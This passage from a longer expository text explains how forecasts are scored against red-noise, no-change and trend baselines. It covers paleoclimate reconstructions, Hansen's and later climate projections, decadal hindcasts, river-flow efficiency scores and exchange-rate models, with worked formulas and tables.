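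Ammann and Wahl (2007), in *The importance of the geophysical context in statistical evaluations*, simulated persistent noise for every proxy in each of the reconstruction's 11 steps. They also discarded surrogates that fitted the calibration period poorly compared with the verification period, since nobody would accept a real reconstruction like that. Ten of the 11 steps were then significant at the 95% level, and the 1400–1449 step at 99%. The screening is reasonable in principle, but a cut-off fixed beforehand would have been more convincing. They chose 0.75 after seeing that the lowest ratio of calibration to verification fit among their own reconstructions was 0.82.

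The two sides also disagreed about whether RE was the right score. McIntyre and McKitrick thought the near-zero squared correlation showed that the high RE was spurious. Wahl and Ammann replied that a reconstruction of slow changes can get the level of a period right while getting individual years wrong, and that rejecting it for low yearly correlation would discard useful information. This is a fair defence of RE, but it leaves the test with very little data. For the 1400–1449 step, the evidence is largely one change in level between two adjacent periods.

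### Climate signal in the surrogates

Ammann and Wahl had a more basic objection to noise modelled on tree rings. If temperature caused some of the slow swings in the rings, then noise with the same persistence inherits part of the climate signal. The threshold would then be too high, and the test would reject good reconstructions. They preferred noise based on the persistence of hemispheric temperature itself, and considered a threshold of zero appropriate for it.

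In their discussion of McShane and Wyner's paper, McIntyre and McKitrick (2011) answered that a strong climate signal would make the slow swings look alike across proxies, but that the graphs look very different from one another.

A rough calculation gives them some support. One estimate puts noise at 86% of the variance of a typical proxy, with a φ of 0.32. If the other 14% is a signal as persistent as hemispheric temperature, the proxy's one-year autocorrelation is 0.14 × 0.6 + 0.86 × 0.32 = 0.36, only 0.04 higher than that of the noise alone. To raise it to 0.5, the signal would have to make up nearly two thirds of the variance. Most of the year-to-year persistence therefore probably comes from the proxies themselves. Over several decades the signal's share could be much larger, so the objection is stronger against surrogates that copy the autocorrelation at every lag.

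### A test with 1,138 proxies

McShane and Wyner tried several nulls on the same data. They used 1,138 proxies to predict Northern Hemisphere land temperatures for 1850–1998. For each of the 120 possible blocks of 30 consecutive years, they fitted a model to the other 119 years, predicted the temperatures in the block and calculated the RMSE. Their main method was the Lasso, a regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets most coefficients to zero.

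They also compared the proxies with forecasts from models closely related to red noise. An ARMA model, which extends red noise to several past values and shocks, predicted the missing years from temperature alone and beat the proxies on 86% of blocks. The proxies beat a constant forecast of the average on 57% of blocks.

For the null hypothesis, they replaced the proxies with 1,138 random series of five kinds. In a separate test, they mixed equal numbers of real and random series and measured the share of random series among those the Lasso kept. If the real series were no more useful than the random ones, that share would be about 50%.

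| Random series | Proxies' typical error, compared with the random series' | Random share of series kept |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | About equal | 37.8% |
| Red noise, φ = 0.25 | Smaller | 43.5% |
| Red noise, φ = 0.4 | Smaller | 47.9% |
| Red noise, each φ copied from a real proxy | Larger | 53.0% |
| Random walks | Larger | 27.9% |

The proxies were not significantly better than the two most persistent kinds of noise on any of the 120 blocks. McShane and Wyner concluded that the proxies do not predict temperature significantly better than random series.

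Random walks can do well here because most of the missing blocks have known temperatures on both sides. The Lasso selects walks that happen to match those temperatures, and a walk that is close at both edges of a block will often stay fairly close in between. This is interpolation, so it would not help estimate the temperature in 1400. Weak red noise loses most of its correlation with earlier values within a year or two, so it cannot interpolate across a block. In the mixed test, the Lasso kept real proxies much more often than random walks, which suggests that the proxies contained information the walks did not.

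The proxies did best on the earliest and latest blocks, where they significantly outperformed white noise. Climate scientists normally verify on these two blocks, and McShane and Wyner suspected that this makes them overconfident. But testing on an end block is closer to the real task, because a reconstruction has thermometer data on only one side of the period it reconstructs.

### Could the test detect a real signal?

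Smerdon (2011), in a discussion of the same paper, ran the test on data known to contain a temperature signal. He took 283 temperature series from around the world and added noise. With 86% red noise or 94% white noise, the noisy series predicted no better than the real proxies and worse than the two most persistent kinds of random series. Yet simple averages of the noisy Northern Hemisphere series had correlations of 0.73 and 0.62 with the hemisphere's temperature. The test missed this clear signal, so it cannot show that the real proxies lack one.

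The choice of regression method was part of the reason. Tingley (2011), in *Spurious predictions with random time series*, simulated 1,138 proxies that each consisted of a common signal and independent noise. With noise four times as large as the signal, any one proxy is nearly useless. But averaging all 1,138 divides the noise by √1,138, or about 34, which reduces it to 12% of the signal. The Lasso loses this advantage because it discards most of the proxies. Its errors were about 7.5 times as large as those of a regression on the average of all the proxies.

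Schmidt, Mann and Rutherford (2011), in another discussion of the paper, likewise objected that one poor method's failure does not show that every method must fail. They added that 30-year blocks are too short for a meaningful test and that the 2008 study that supplied the data had used 46-year blocks.

McShane and Wyner (2011), in *Rejoinder*, replied that Tingley had fixed the Lasso's penalty at an unusually small value and that his simulated data did not look like real proxies. They reported the same results with blocks of 60 years and with many other regression methods. When they tried averaging, the real proxies had smaller mean errors than every kind of random series, but the averages predicted much worse than the ARMA model and no better than a constant.

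Whether the proxies beat noise therefore depended on the method as well as the kind of noise. The proxies beat all five kinds on average when the method was averaging, but only the weakly persistent kinds when it was the Lasso. McShane and Wyner called statistical significance fickle in this setting.

They endorsed a better test, proposed by another discussant, Alexey Kaplan. In this test, proxies have to improve an ARMA model's predictions when added to it. They do not have to beat the model on their own, because its advantage comes from nearby thermometer readings and disappears within a few decades. A researcher can first fit a model to temperature's own past, then add the real proxies and compare the improvement with that from adding random series instead. The test therefore uses red noise as both the baseline and the null.

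### What rejecting the null does not show

A score that red noise almost never reaches is evidence against red noise, but not necessarily evidence for the model. A shared trend alone can produce such a score. McIntyre and McKitrick pointed out in a 2011 comment that sediment from Lake Korttajärvi in Finland increased sharply in recent times because of bridge building and other construction. Temperatures rose over the same period, so the two series have a correlation that stationary red noise would seldom match, but this is not evidence that the sediment records temperature. Long memory or a cycle can also produce a score that red noise seldom reaches, even when the predictor and outcome are unrelated.

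The p-value is also a poor measure of the size of the skill. With enough data, a correlation of 0.1 can be highly significant, even though a forecast with that correlation removes only 1% of the squared error of climatology.

Success in the test period also does not establish what happened outside it. McShane and Wyner fitted 27 models to the 93 proxies that go back about 1,000 years. All had similar errors in the thermometer era, but their reconstructions of earlier temperatures differed greatly. Some had a hockey-stick shape, while others put medieval temperatures as high as recent ones. Schmidt and colleagues attributed part of this difference to 36 tree-ring records that did not meet the minimum of eight trees' cores, and part to models with too many principal components. McShane and Wyner's preferred model gave an 80% probability that 1997–2006 was the warmest decade of the millennium.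 With the weaker records removed and four components instead of ten, Schmidt and colleagues got up to 99%. They still kept to the more cautious "likely", because the figure depends on the method and leaves out possible systematic errors in the proxies.

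## Judging climate simulations and projections

Most simulations of future climate do not start from today's weather, so climate scientists cannot score them like weather forecasts. Over several decades, whether a simulation outperforms the baseline can depend on whether that baseline is a constant temperature or a continuing trend.

### A simulation without the real weather

Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, describe how modellers usually set up a long simulation. Modellers start it far in the past, often from an assumed pre-industrial state, and from about 1850 onwards they add observed forcings, which are outside influences on the climate such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions. The simulation is free-running, meaning that modellers do not correct its weather with observations, so its storms and El Niños need not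 occur on the same dates as real ones.

Weather is chaotic, so its exact course cannot be predicted beyond a couple of weeks. RealClimate (2008), a site run by climate scientists, therefore considers it useless to compare a free-running simulation with the real weather at a given place and time. Even a perfect model's weather would be unrelated to the real weather, so the model would do no better than a random draw from the record, which has a skill score of −1 against climatology.

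Researchers can test the statistics of simulated weather, such as its average, its variability and how long anomalies last. Vyushin and colleagues, for example, checked the year-to-year persistence of temperature in 17 climate models.

The response to forcings can also be tested. Write the real temperature as f(t) + x(t), where f is the response and x is the weather, with variance σ², and let g(t) be the model's response. Averaging n simulations with different weather gives an error of

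MSE = [g(t) − f(t)]² + σ²(1 + 1/n)

Adding more simulations reduces the last term towards σ² but not below it, because there is only one real climate to compare them with. Researchers reduce it further by averaging the observations over many years or fitting a trend.

If the global average temperature varies by about 0.1 °C from year to year and rises by 0.02 °C a year, the fitted trend takes about 11 years to reach twice its standard error. In practice it takes longer, because warm years tend to come in groups.

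The years after a projection's publication provide the best evidence for judging it, because modellers know the temperature record of the past century and may have adjusted their models to it. In a commentary on Fildes and Kourentzes' article, Keenlyside (2011) notes that researchers have traditionally judged climate models by how well they reproduce the climate, not by how well they predict it.

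### No change or the same trend

For a 30-year projection, the "no change" baseline usually assumes that the average of recent years will continue. A single year is a poor starting point because El Niño may have made it unusually warm. The main alternative baseline extends a straight line fitted to recent years.

Suppose the true trend is b degrees a year and continues, and the weather varies independently from year to year with variance σ². A forecaster uses the last n years, and the target year is D years after the middle of that period. The two errors are approximately

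MSE(no change) = b²D² + σ²(1 + 1/n)

MSE(trend) = (12σ²/n³)D² + σ²(1 + 1/n)

12σ²/n³ is the squared standard error of the fitted trend, so extrapolation is more accurate when the true trend is larger than that standard error. With σ = 0.1 °C, the threshold is 0.11 °C per decade for a 10-year record and 0.04 °C per decade for a 20-year record.

If the climate is warming by 0.2 °C per decade, 20 years of data are plenty for extrapolating the trend. Thirty years after the record ends, the extrapolated trend has an RMSE of 0.19 °C, compared with 0.81 °C for a forecast of no change. Any model that projects roughly the right warming will easily beat the no-change forecast, so a high score against that forecast is weak evidence for the model.

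Extrapolation is weak because it assumes that the trend will continue. The cooling of 1880–1910 and the warming of 1910–1940 both ended abruptly, and extending either would have given a worse forecast than assuming no change.

### Hansen's 1988 projection

On 23 June 1988 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun. Hansen's model projected temperatures for three scenarios. Scenario A had high emissions, C had drastic cuts, and B was in between. Hansen considered B perhaps the most plausible.

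Hargreaves (2010), in *Skill and uncertainty in climate models*, found that the forecast had skill relative to a baseline of no change in temperature. She chose that baseline because holding the temperature constant had worked better on average than extending a trend when she tested 20-year forecasts on the historical record. About twenty years after the testimony, the projection was running too warm but was still much closer to the observations than the no-change baseline.

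Choosing the baseline by its past performance is a sound rule, because it uses only what people could have known in 1988. Someone who extended the warming since 1975 might have come closer than Hansen's projection, but earlier trends gave little reason to trust that method. Today the same rule would probably favour a trend baseline.

The observed warming was also near the top of the range of earlier 20-year trends, so it would have been unlikely if the climate had only been varying as before. However, this is only one forecast of one quantity. Hargreaves had only a printed graph of global temperature, because the surviving computer code had changed and no longer gave the same results.

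### Seventeen projections against no change

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, applied Hargreaves's approach to 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each with observations from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They left a 2007 projection out of the main analysis because ten years were too few. Their score is

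skill = 1 − RMSE(projected trend)/RMSE(zero trend)

where both errors are measured against the observed trend. For a projected trend m and a single observed trend o, this is 1 − |m − o|/|o|. A projection with half the observed warming scores 0.5, and so does one with one and a half times as much. Every projection between zero and twice the observed warming has positive skill.

A model can simulate the climate well and still project the wrong temperature because people emitted more or less than its authors assumed. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also scored the warming per unit of forcing. They expressed it as an implied transient climate response (TCR), roughly the warming by the time that steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled:

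TCR = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

Here ΔT is the temperature change, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. They estimated the ratio ΔT/ΔF by regression for both the model and the observations.

Hansen's scenario B projected about 54% too much warming, but its forcing also rose 27% faster than the actual forcing. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore too high by a factor of only 1.54/1.27 = 1.21, which gives a skill of 0.79.

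| Projection | Skill in temperature trend | Skill after correcting for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen, 1981, scenario 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
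| IPCC, 2001 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

(The IPCC is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research.)

All 17 projections beat a no-change baseline on both measures. Ten were statistically consistent with the observed temperature trend before the correction, and 14 were after it. The average skill was 0.69 with and without the correction, because it raised eight scores and lowered eight others.

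Some scores fell because the correction exposed errors that had cancelled out. Mitchell's model was too sensitive but used too little forcing, so its temperature trend was nearly right. Several other models from the 1970s left out the slow warming of the oceans and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, omissions that had opposite effects on projected warming.

Gavin Schmidt, one of the paper's authors, writes in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the correction does not work well when forcing changes unevenly. In Hansen's scenario C, forcing is roughly constant after 2000 while the ocean is still catching up, so warming and forcing are no longer proportional. The true forcing is also uncertain, mainly because of aerosols, the small airborne particles that mostly cool the climate. For Manabe's 1970 projection, the correction widened the uncertainty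 range of the skill score from between 0.57 and 0.99 to between −0.11 and 0.94. Ranges this wide make "consistent with observations" a fairly easy standard to meet.

The models give air temperature everywhere, whereas the observations use water temperature over the sea. This difference lowers the observed trend by about 7%, which also biases the comparison against the models.

Assuming no change in temperature was a reasonable baseline for the early projections. In the 1970s scientists thought that the world had been cooling for decades, and extending that trend would have been even less accurate. By 2001 the no-change baseline was much too easy to beat. The IPCC's 2001 projection has a skill of 0.81 against it, which means the projected trend was off by about 19%. Hausfather and colleagues did not compare the projection with an extrapolated trend, but if such a trend had been off by 10%,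 the projection's skill against it would have been 1 − 0.19/0.10 = −0.9.

They do not seem to have published scores for the years after 2017. The record warmth of 2023 and 2024 has probably improved the scores of projections that had been too warm.

### The case for no change

Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making*, argued that a forecast of no change in temperature is accurate enough for policy. They considered it the appropriate baseline because an 800,000-year Antarctic ice-core record shows large, irregular temperature swings with no obvious trend.

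They tested it on the global temperature record for 1850–2007 from the UK's Hadley Centre. Each year's temperature served as the forecast for every later year, up to 100 years ahead, which produced 10,750 forecasts. The mean absolute error was 0.18 °C at 20 years, 0.24 °C at 50 years and less than 0.4 °C at 100 years. They argued that with errors this small, even perfect forecasts would be unlikely to help policymakers.

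They then compared the no-change forecast with the IPCC's 1992 projection of 0.03 °C of warming a year. In the table, a relative error below 1 means that the IPCC rate was more accurate than the no-change forecast.

| Period and starting point | Temperature record | Relative error of the IPCC rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2008, starting from 1991 | Hadley | 0.98 |
| 1992–2008, starting from 1991 | Satellite | 1.82 |
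| 1992–2008, starting from every year | Hadley | 0.84 |
| 1992–2008, starting from every year | Satellite | 0.95 |
| 1851–1975, starting from every year | Hadley | 7.67 |

The last result tests a forecast that nobody made, because the IPCC's rate was for the emissions expected after 1990, and greenhouse gas concentrations rose far more slowly in the nineteenth century. A rate of 0.03 °C a year amounts to 3 °C in a century, so it was bound to do badly. Green and colleagues justified the test by imagining scientists in 1850 who noticed exponential growth in greenhouse gases and projected this warming. They presented it as an illustration of how to validate a forecast, and admitted that the period was not strictly independent of the projection.

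The no-change forecast had small errors for a similar reason. Most of the forecasts were for years when human influence on the climate was weaker, so those errors are little evidence of how accurate it would be over a century with much stronger forcing.

The results for 1992–2008 are a fair test but a short one. Suppose the climate warms by 0.018 °C a year, a projection has 0.03 °C, and single years vary by 0.1 °C. Measured by RMSE from a single starting year, the projection's skill against no change is

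1 − √[(0.012²k² + 0.02)/(0.018²k² + 0.02)]

after k years. This is 0.08 at five years and 0.31 at thirty. At first the year-to-year variation dominates both errors and hides the difference. Hausfather and colleagues' score of 0.63 for the IPCC's 1990 projection, which the 1992 one updated, comes from 27 years of data and uses the trend instead of single years.

Green and colleagues also forecast that every year for the rest of the century would be within 0.5 °C of 2008. Both 2023 and 2024 were more than 0.5 °C warmer than 2008.

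Their demand that climate models beat a simple baseline is still reasonable, and Fildes and Kourentzes tested climate models against better baselines. They forecast global temperature 10 and 20 years ahead using several statistical methods and compared the results with those of HadCM3, a Hadley Centre climate model, and DePreSys, a version of it that starts from observed conditions. The simple methods were at least as accurate as the climate models.

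Fildes and Kourentzes also tested whether one forecast "encompasses" another, meaning that the second adds nothing to the accuracy of the first. HadCM3's forecasts did not encompass the statistical ones, whose trends contained information missing from the model. They recommended combining the two kinds of forecast.

Fildes and Kourentzes considered their findings further evidence of global warming, not support for a forecast of no change. They questioned only whether complex models predicted warming better than simple ones over a decade or two. They found limited evidence that annual carbon dioxide emissions help to predict temperature over that period. But emissions and temperature have both risen fairly steadily, so a trend already captures much of what emissions could add.

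Green and Soon, in *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, replied that forecasting a trend may help for a few years but that the benefit rapidly disappears beyond ten years. They recommended shrinking the trend as the lead time grows. Shrinking it is sensible when the trend has no known cause, but makes the forecast worse when the cause is a growing forcing.

### Forecasts that start from observations

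Decadal predictions cover roughly the next one to ten years. Unlike free-running simulations, they start from the observed state of the ocean and atmosphere so that they might predict slow natural variations as well as the response to forcing. Researchers can therefore score them year by year against persistence.

If a model's own climate is too cold, a forecast started from observations will drift towards that colder climate. Forecasters usually correct for the drift by subtracting the average error of past forecasts at the same lead time, which assumes that it will stay the same as the climate changes.

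Suckling and Smith (2013), in *An Evaluation of Decadal Probability Forecasts from State-of-the-Art Climate Models*, tested hindcasts from four models in the European ENSEMBLES project. Hindcasts are forecasts of past periods, started from the conditions at the time. Each model produced three ten-year simulations from each of at most nine starting dates, spaced five years apart from 1960.

Their strongest baseline was "dynamic climatology", which adds past temperature changes to the latest temperature. To forecast k years ahead from year t, it produces the set of values

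X(t) + [X(s + k) − X(s)]

for every available starting year s in the record. If the latest anomaly is 0.40 °C and past three-year changes include −0.05, +0.02 and +0.10 °C, the forecasts include 0.35, 0.42 and 0.50 °C. It is a persistence forecast with a realistic spread, and it includes the average warming of the period.

They scored each forecast by −log₂ p, where p is the probability density it gave to the actual outcome. A difference of one bit means that one forecast gave the outcome twice the density that the other did.

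Dynamic climatology beat a fixed climatology by about one bit at all lead times. None of the four models was significantly better than dynamic climatology at any lead time, and all four were systematically worse, in some cases by four bits, or a factor of 16. The models also tended to do worse than plain persistence, particularly at longer lead times, although the uncertainty was large.

The first comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because dynamic climatology used temperature changes from after the forecast date. Suckling and Smith repeated it using only earlier data, and the baseline did about as well. It also beat a straight-line trend, so the warming trend alone does not explain its success.

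However, nine starting dates and three simulations per model are very few, and a later set of hindcasts gave a better result. HadCM3, with ten simulations started in each year from 1960 to 2009, assigned the observed outcome about 70% more probability than dynamic climatology did one year ahead, and about 40% more at longer lead times. Part of this advantage may be false skill, because some hindcasts of this generation included volcanic eruptions that forecasters could not have known about in advance.

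### Many-variable red noise

A global average hides regional differences. *An Empirical Benchmark for Decadal Forecasts of Global Surface Temperature Anomalies* (Newman, 2013) forecasts temperature maps with a linear inverse model, the many-variable form of red noise. Newman summarized each map of land and sea temperatures for 1901–2009 with 17 numbers and estimated how each map led to the one a year later.

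Newman compared the linear inverse model with climate models from CMIP5, an international project in which modelling centres run the same experiments. For hindcasts starting between 1960 and 2000, Newman found that the linear inverse model was about as skilful as the climate models at lead times of 2–5 and 6–9 years, and sometimes better. It was clearly better than damped persistence applied to each place separately.

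Most of the long-range skill came from three slowly changing patterns, and largely from the warming trend. El Niño can't be predicted that far ahead, so it acted as noise and lowered skill in the tropics and the North Pacific. The climate models and the linear inverse model had skill in similar places, which suggests both were predicting mostly the same slow changes.

Newman tested the linear inverse model by leaving out a tenth of the data at a time and forecasting that part from the rest. This kept each target out of the fit, but the fit still used data from later decades, which a real forecaster would not have. The CMIP5 models had a comparable advantage, since their developers knew the temperature record. Newman concluded in the slides that decadal climate models needed to beat the linear inverse model and did not yet do so.

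In *Can we trust climate models?*, Hargreaves and Annan (2014) considered the projected warming over a century credible, along with broad patterns such as faster warming over land and at high latitudes. But they found few results with useful skill for periods of a few years to a decade.

A stronger baseline would include the cause of the trend. One option is to regress temperature on the carbon dioxide concentration C and apply damped persistence to what is left:

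F(t + k) = a + bC(t + k) + φᵏ[T(t) − a − bC(t)]

Unlike ordinary damped persistence, this baseline does not pull the forecast back towards an outdated average. It requires a forecast of the concentration C, but C is fairly easy to predict over a decade. This is the right baseline for finding out what a complex model adds to the most important piece of climate physics, though some would object that the baseline already contains that piece.

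Decadal prediction has since become routine. In May 2025 the WMO published a forecast from several centres that gave an 80% chance that at least one year in 2025–2029 would be warmer than 2024, the warmest year on record. Steady warming alone would make a new record likely within a few years, so a correct forecast would be weak evidence of the models' skill. Researchers now often compare decadal predictions with free-running simulations from the same model. This comparison measures what starting from observations contributes, but not whether the model beats a simple statistical forecast.

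### River simulations

Hydrologists face the same choice of baseline. A typical river model calculates flow from rainfall and temperature without using the measured flow, so it is free-running too. The usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, call perhaps the most widely used relative measure for forecasts of several series. With simulated flow z(t), observed flow y(t) and average observed flow ȳ,

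NSE = 1 − Σ[z(t) − y(t)]²/Σ[y(t) − ȳ]²

The persistence index (PI) uses the last observed flow as the baseline instead:

PI = 1 − Σ[z(t) − y(t)]²/Σ[y(t) − y(t − 1)]²

An NSE of zero therefore means that the simulation is as accurate as using the average flow, and a persistence index of zero means that it is as accurate as using yesterday's flow. In the following example, a river's flow falls slowly after a flood, and the simulation matches the shape of the decline but is always 5 m³/s too high.

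| Flow (m³/s) | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 50 | 48 | 44 | 39 | 33 | 28 | 24 |
| Simulated | – | 53 | 49 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 29 |
| Yesterday's flow | – | 50 | 48 | 44 | 39 | 33 | 28 |

Over days 1 to 6 the average flow is 36. The sum of squared errors is 150 for the simulation, 434 for the average flow and 122 for yesterday's flow, so

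NSE = 1 − 150/434 = 0.65

PI = 1 − 150/122 = −0.23

The simulation predicts river flow much better than the average does, but worse than repeating yesterday's measurement. Both scores are correct, and which one to use depends on the purpose. A flood forecaster who has yesterday's measurement should use the persistence index, which compares the simulation with repeating that measurement. An engineer who wants to know how a river would respond to a drier climate has no measurements from that future, so the simulation's poor score on this index matters much less.

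The example also shows how a forecaster could use a simulation with a negative persistence index. On day 1 the simulation is 5 m³/s too high. Subtracting that error from the next day's simulated flow gives exactly 44 m³/s, and the same correction works on every later day. Real errors are less regular, but a simulation that forecasts poorly on its own may still improve a forecast that starts from the latest measurement.

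The NSE has the usual weaknesses of a constant-average baseline. Taking the average from the test period makes the baseline slightly too strong, but ignoring the seasons makes it far too weak for a river with a large seasonal cycle. Hydrologists have developed variants of the score for seasonal rivers.

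## No-change baselines in economics, epidemics and other fields

Hydrologists can score a simulation against yesterday's flow because a river's flow tends to stay close to its recent level. Prices, infections and wars also tend to persist, and forecasters in those fields adopted much the same baseline. Economists call it the no-change or random-walk forecast.

### Why no change is hard to beat for a price

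Persistence is the best forecast of a random walk because nobody can predict the later shocks. If X(t) is today's value and each shock has variance s², any forecast f for k steps ahead has a mean squared error of

MSE = ks² + [f − X(t)]²

The first term is the same for every forecaster. The second is zero only when f = X(t), so any forecast other than the latest value is worse.

Market prices come close to a random walk because people trade on forecasts. If traders knew that the euro would cost 5% more next month, they would buy it today and push the price up immediately. Later price changes come mostly from news.

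As with temperature, extending even a real trend improves a forecast only if the trend is larger than the standard error of its estimate. For a currency with monthly changes of about 3% and 44 months of data, that standard error is 0.45% a month, or more than 5% a year.

### Theil's U and the mean absolute scaled error

Economists often report the ratio of a model's error to that of no change. The version named after the econometrician Henri Theil is, in its simplest form,

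U = RMSE(model)/RMSE(no change)

A value below 1 means the model is better, and 1 − U is its skill score in RMSE. (Theil also proposed a different U that always lies between 0 and 1. It does not compare a model with no change, so authors need to state which one they used.)

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It divides the model's mean absolute error by the average size of the one-step changes in the training data:

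MASE = MAE(model, test period)/MAE(no change, training period)

For seasonal data, the denominator uses the change from the same season in the previous cycle. Calculating the denominator from the training period avoids dividing by zero when a series stays flat during a short test period.

Suppose a shop's monthly sales, in thousands, are 20, 22, 21, 24 and 23 in the training period. The changes are 2, −1, 3 and −1, with an average size of 1.75. The test covers the next four months:

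| Month | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 26 | 30 | 29 | 33 |
| Model | 25 | 28 | 31 | 31 |
| No change | 23 | 26 | 30 | 29 |

The model's squared errors add up to 13 and the no-change forecast's add up to 42, so U = √(13/42) = 0.56. The model's mean absolute error is 1.75, so its MASE is 1.75/1.75 = 1.00.

A MASE of 1 is better than no change here, because sales varied more in the test months and the no-change forecast had a mean absolute error of 3, or a MASE of 1.71. Comparing the model with no change therefore requires the MASE of both. The same problem arises when the model forecasts several steps ahead but the denominator uses one-step changes.

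### Exchange rates

In the 1970s economists had several respected models of exchange rates that fitted past data well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of them on new data by forecasting the dollar's rate against the German mark, the yen, the pound and a trade-weighted group of currencies one to twelve months ahead. Their data began in March 1973 and their forecasts in November 1976, and they re-estimated every model each month until June 1981.

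The models needed future values of interest rates, money supplies and incomes, and Meese and Rogoff used the values that actually occurred. Even with this advantage, none of the main versions of the three models had a lower RMSE than a no-change forecast at any horizon.

The next table gives the errors, roughly in percent, for a variant that predicts the exchange rate from the two countries' relative price levels.

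| RMSE | No change, 1 month | Price model, 1 month | No change, 12 months | Price model, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 3.31 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 3.70 | 18.31 | 21.80 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 2.57 | 9.96 | 12.51 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1.99 | 2.18 | 8.65 | 10.48 |

Theil's U is between 1.00 and 1.10 at one month and between 1.17 and 1.26 at twelve.

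The no-change forecast still had large errors, and they grew faster than those of a true random walk, which increase with the square root of the horizon. For the yen, a one-month error of 3.70 would grow to 3.70 × √12, or 12.8, at twelve months, but the observed error was 18.31. The yen may have had trends that a better model could have used, but the faster growth could also be due to chance, because the test period contains fewer than five separate twelve-month intervals.

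A few variants did beat the no-change forecast, including one for the trade-weighted dollar at twelve months. Combined pairs of forecasts sometimes beat it too, but no pair did so for more than one exchange rate.

*Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* (Engel, Mark and West, 2007) argues that beating a random walk is too strict a test, because the standard models themselves imply that exchange rates should be hard to forecast. If today's rate already reflects what people expect about interest rates and prices, a correct model will explain the rate but predict little of its next change.

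Engel, Mark and West also criticize the use of actual future values. Rearranging a model's equation changes which future quantities the researcher has to supply, which can make the same theory look much better or much worse. Their objections are good reasons not to reject a theory just because it forecasts less accurately than a no-change baseline, but they don't help someone who needs a forecast.

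Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, report that a standard model now fits the dollar's exchange rate very well, which they attribute to better monetary policy. However, they measure how well the model explains past movements, and Meese and Rogoff's models had also passed tests of that kind.

### Forty years of attempts to beat no change

In *Exchange rate predictability*, Jackson and Magkonis (2024) collected 8,413 published ratios of a model's RMSE to that of a no-change forecast. The ratios averaged 1.042, with a standard deviation of 0.23, so the models' RMSE was about 4% higher on average. An average above 1 is more striking because researchers can choose which models to publish.

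Models based on purchasing power parity, the idea that exchange rates move until goods cost about the same in both countries, had ratios about 7% lower than models based on money supplies. Each extra year in the forecast horizon lowered the ratio by about 2%. Nonlinear and structural models did 5–6% worse than simple linear ones.

Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, found that simple linear models with few parameters did best and that a random walk without drift was the hardest baseline to beat. She reports no success with purchasing power parity at horizons under two or three years. She favours predictors based on how central banks respond to inflation and economic slack, though these worked only for some countries and periods.

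Using monthly averages as a baseline can also make a model look more skilful than it is. Suppose an exchange rate follows a random walk, its changes from one month-end to the next have variance S², and the target is next month's average rate. Repeating this month's average gives an MSE of about ⅔S², while repeating the rate on the last day of the month gives about ⅓S², because that rate is more recent. A model that uses the month-end rate can therefore have an RMSE 29% lower than the monthly-average baseline without being able to predict changes in the exchange rate.

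*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper by McCarthy and Snudden, found this effect in real data. For effective exchange rates, which average a currency's value against several others, the month-average baseline was much weaker than the month-end one. They conclude that this casts doubt on earlier results for average rates. Using daily data instead of monthly averages improved accuracy by up to 40%.

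*Economic Fundamentals and Short-Run Exchange Rate Prediction* (Filippou, Rapach and colleagues, 2026) used machine learning to forecast ten currencies one month ahead between 1995 and 2020. It combined ten measures for each country, such as inflation and interest rates, with six measures of global conditions, for 70 predictors in all. The average of its two methods' forecasts had an MSE 1.86% lower than the no-change forecast overall and 3.41% lower for the pound. Most of the gain came in periods of financial stress, when exchange rates followed interest rates and inflation more closely.

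A 1.86% lower MSE means an RMSE less than 1% lower, which would be too small to see on a graph but can still be worth money. In Filippou and colleagues' simulation, an investor who used the machine-learning forecasts outperformed one who assumed no change by the equivalent of 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points a year.

Kılıç (2026), in *Virtue or Mirage?*, used two established sets of predictors and changed only the method, to a model with 12,000 artificial features. The model significantly beat the no-change forecast for at most three of eight currencies. Its average skill score across the eight was never above zero, however strongly Kılıç restrained the model from overfitting. The two papers suggest that the gains in the first came more from the added information than from the method's complexity, although the papers also differ in the currencies and periods they cover.

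Economists have also refined the statistical test. Write g for the change a model predicts and c for the actual change. Then

MSE(no change) − MSE(model) = 2⟨gc⟩ − ⟨g²⟩

A model with useless predictors still makes small, random predictions, which add ⟨g²⟩ to its mean squared error. The Clark–West test, which both 2026 papers use, removes this term and checks whether ⟨gc⟩ is positive, to test whether the predictors contain information. A model can pass the test and still have a larger error than the no-change forecast, so a significant result should be reported with the errors.

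### Inflation

For decades economists forecast inflation with the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to rise when unemployment is low. In 2001, Atkeson and Ohanian's *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* compared such forecasts with the assumption that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year.

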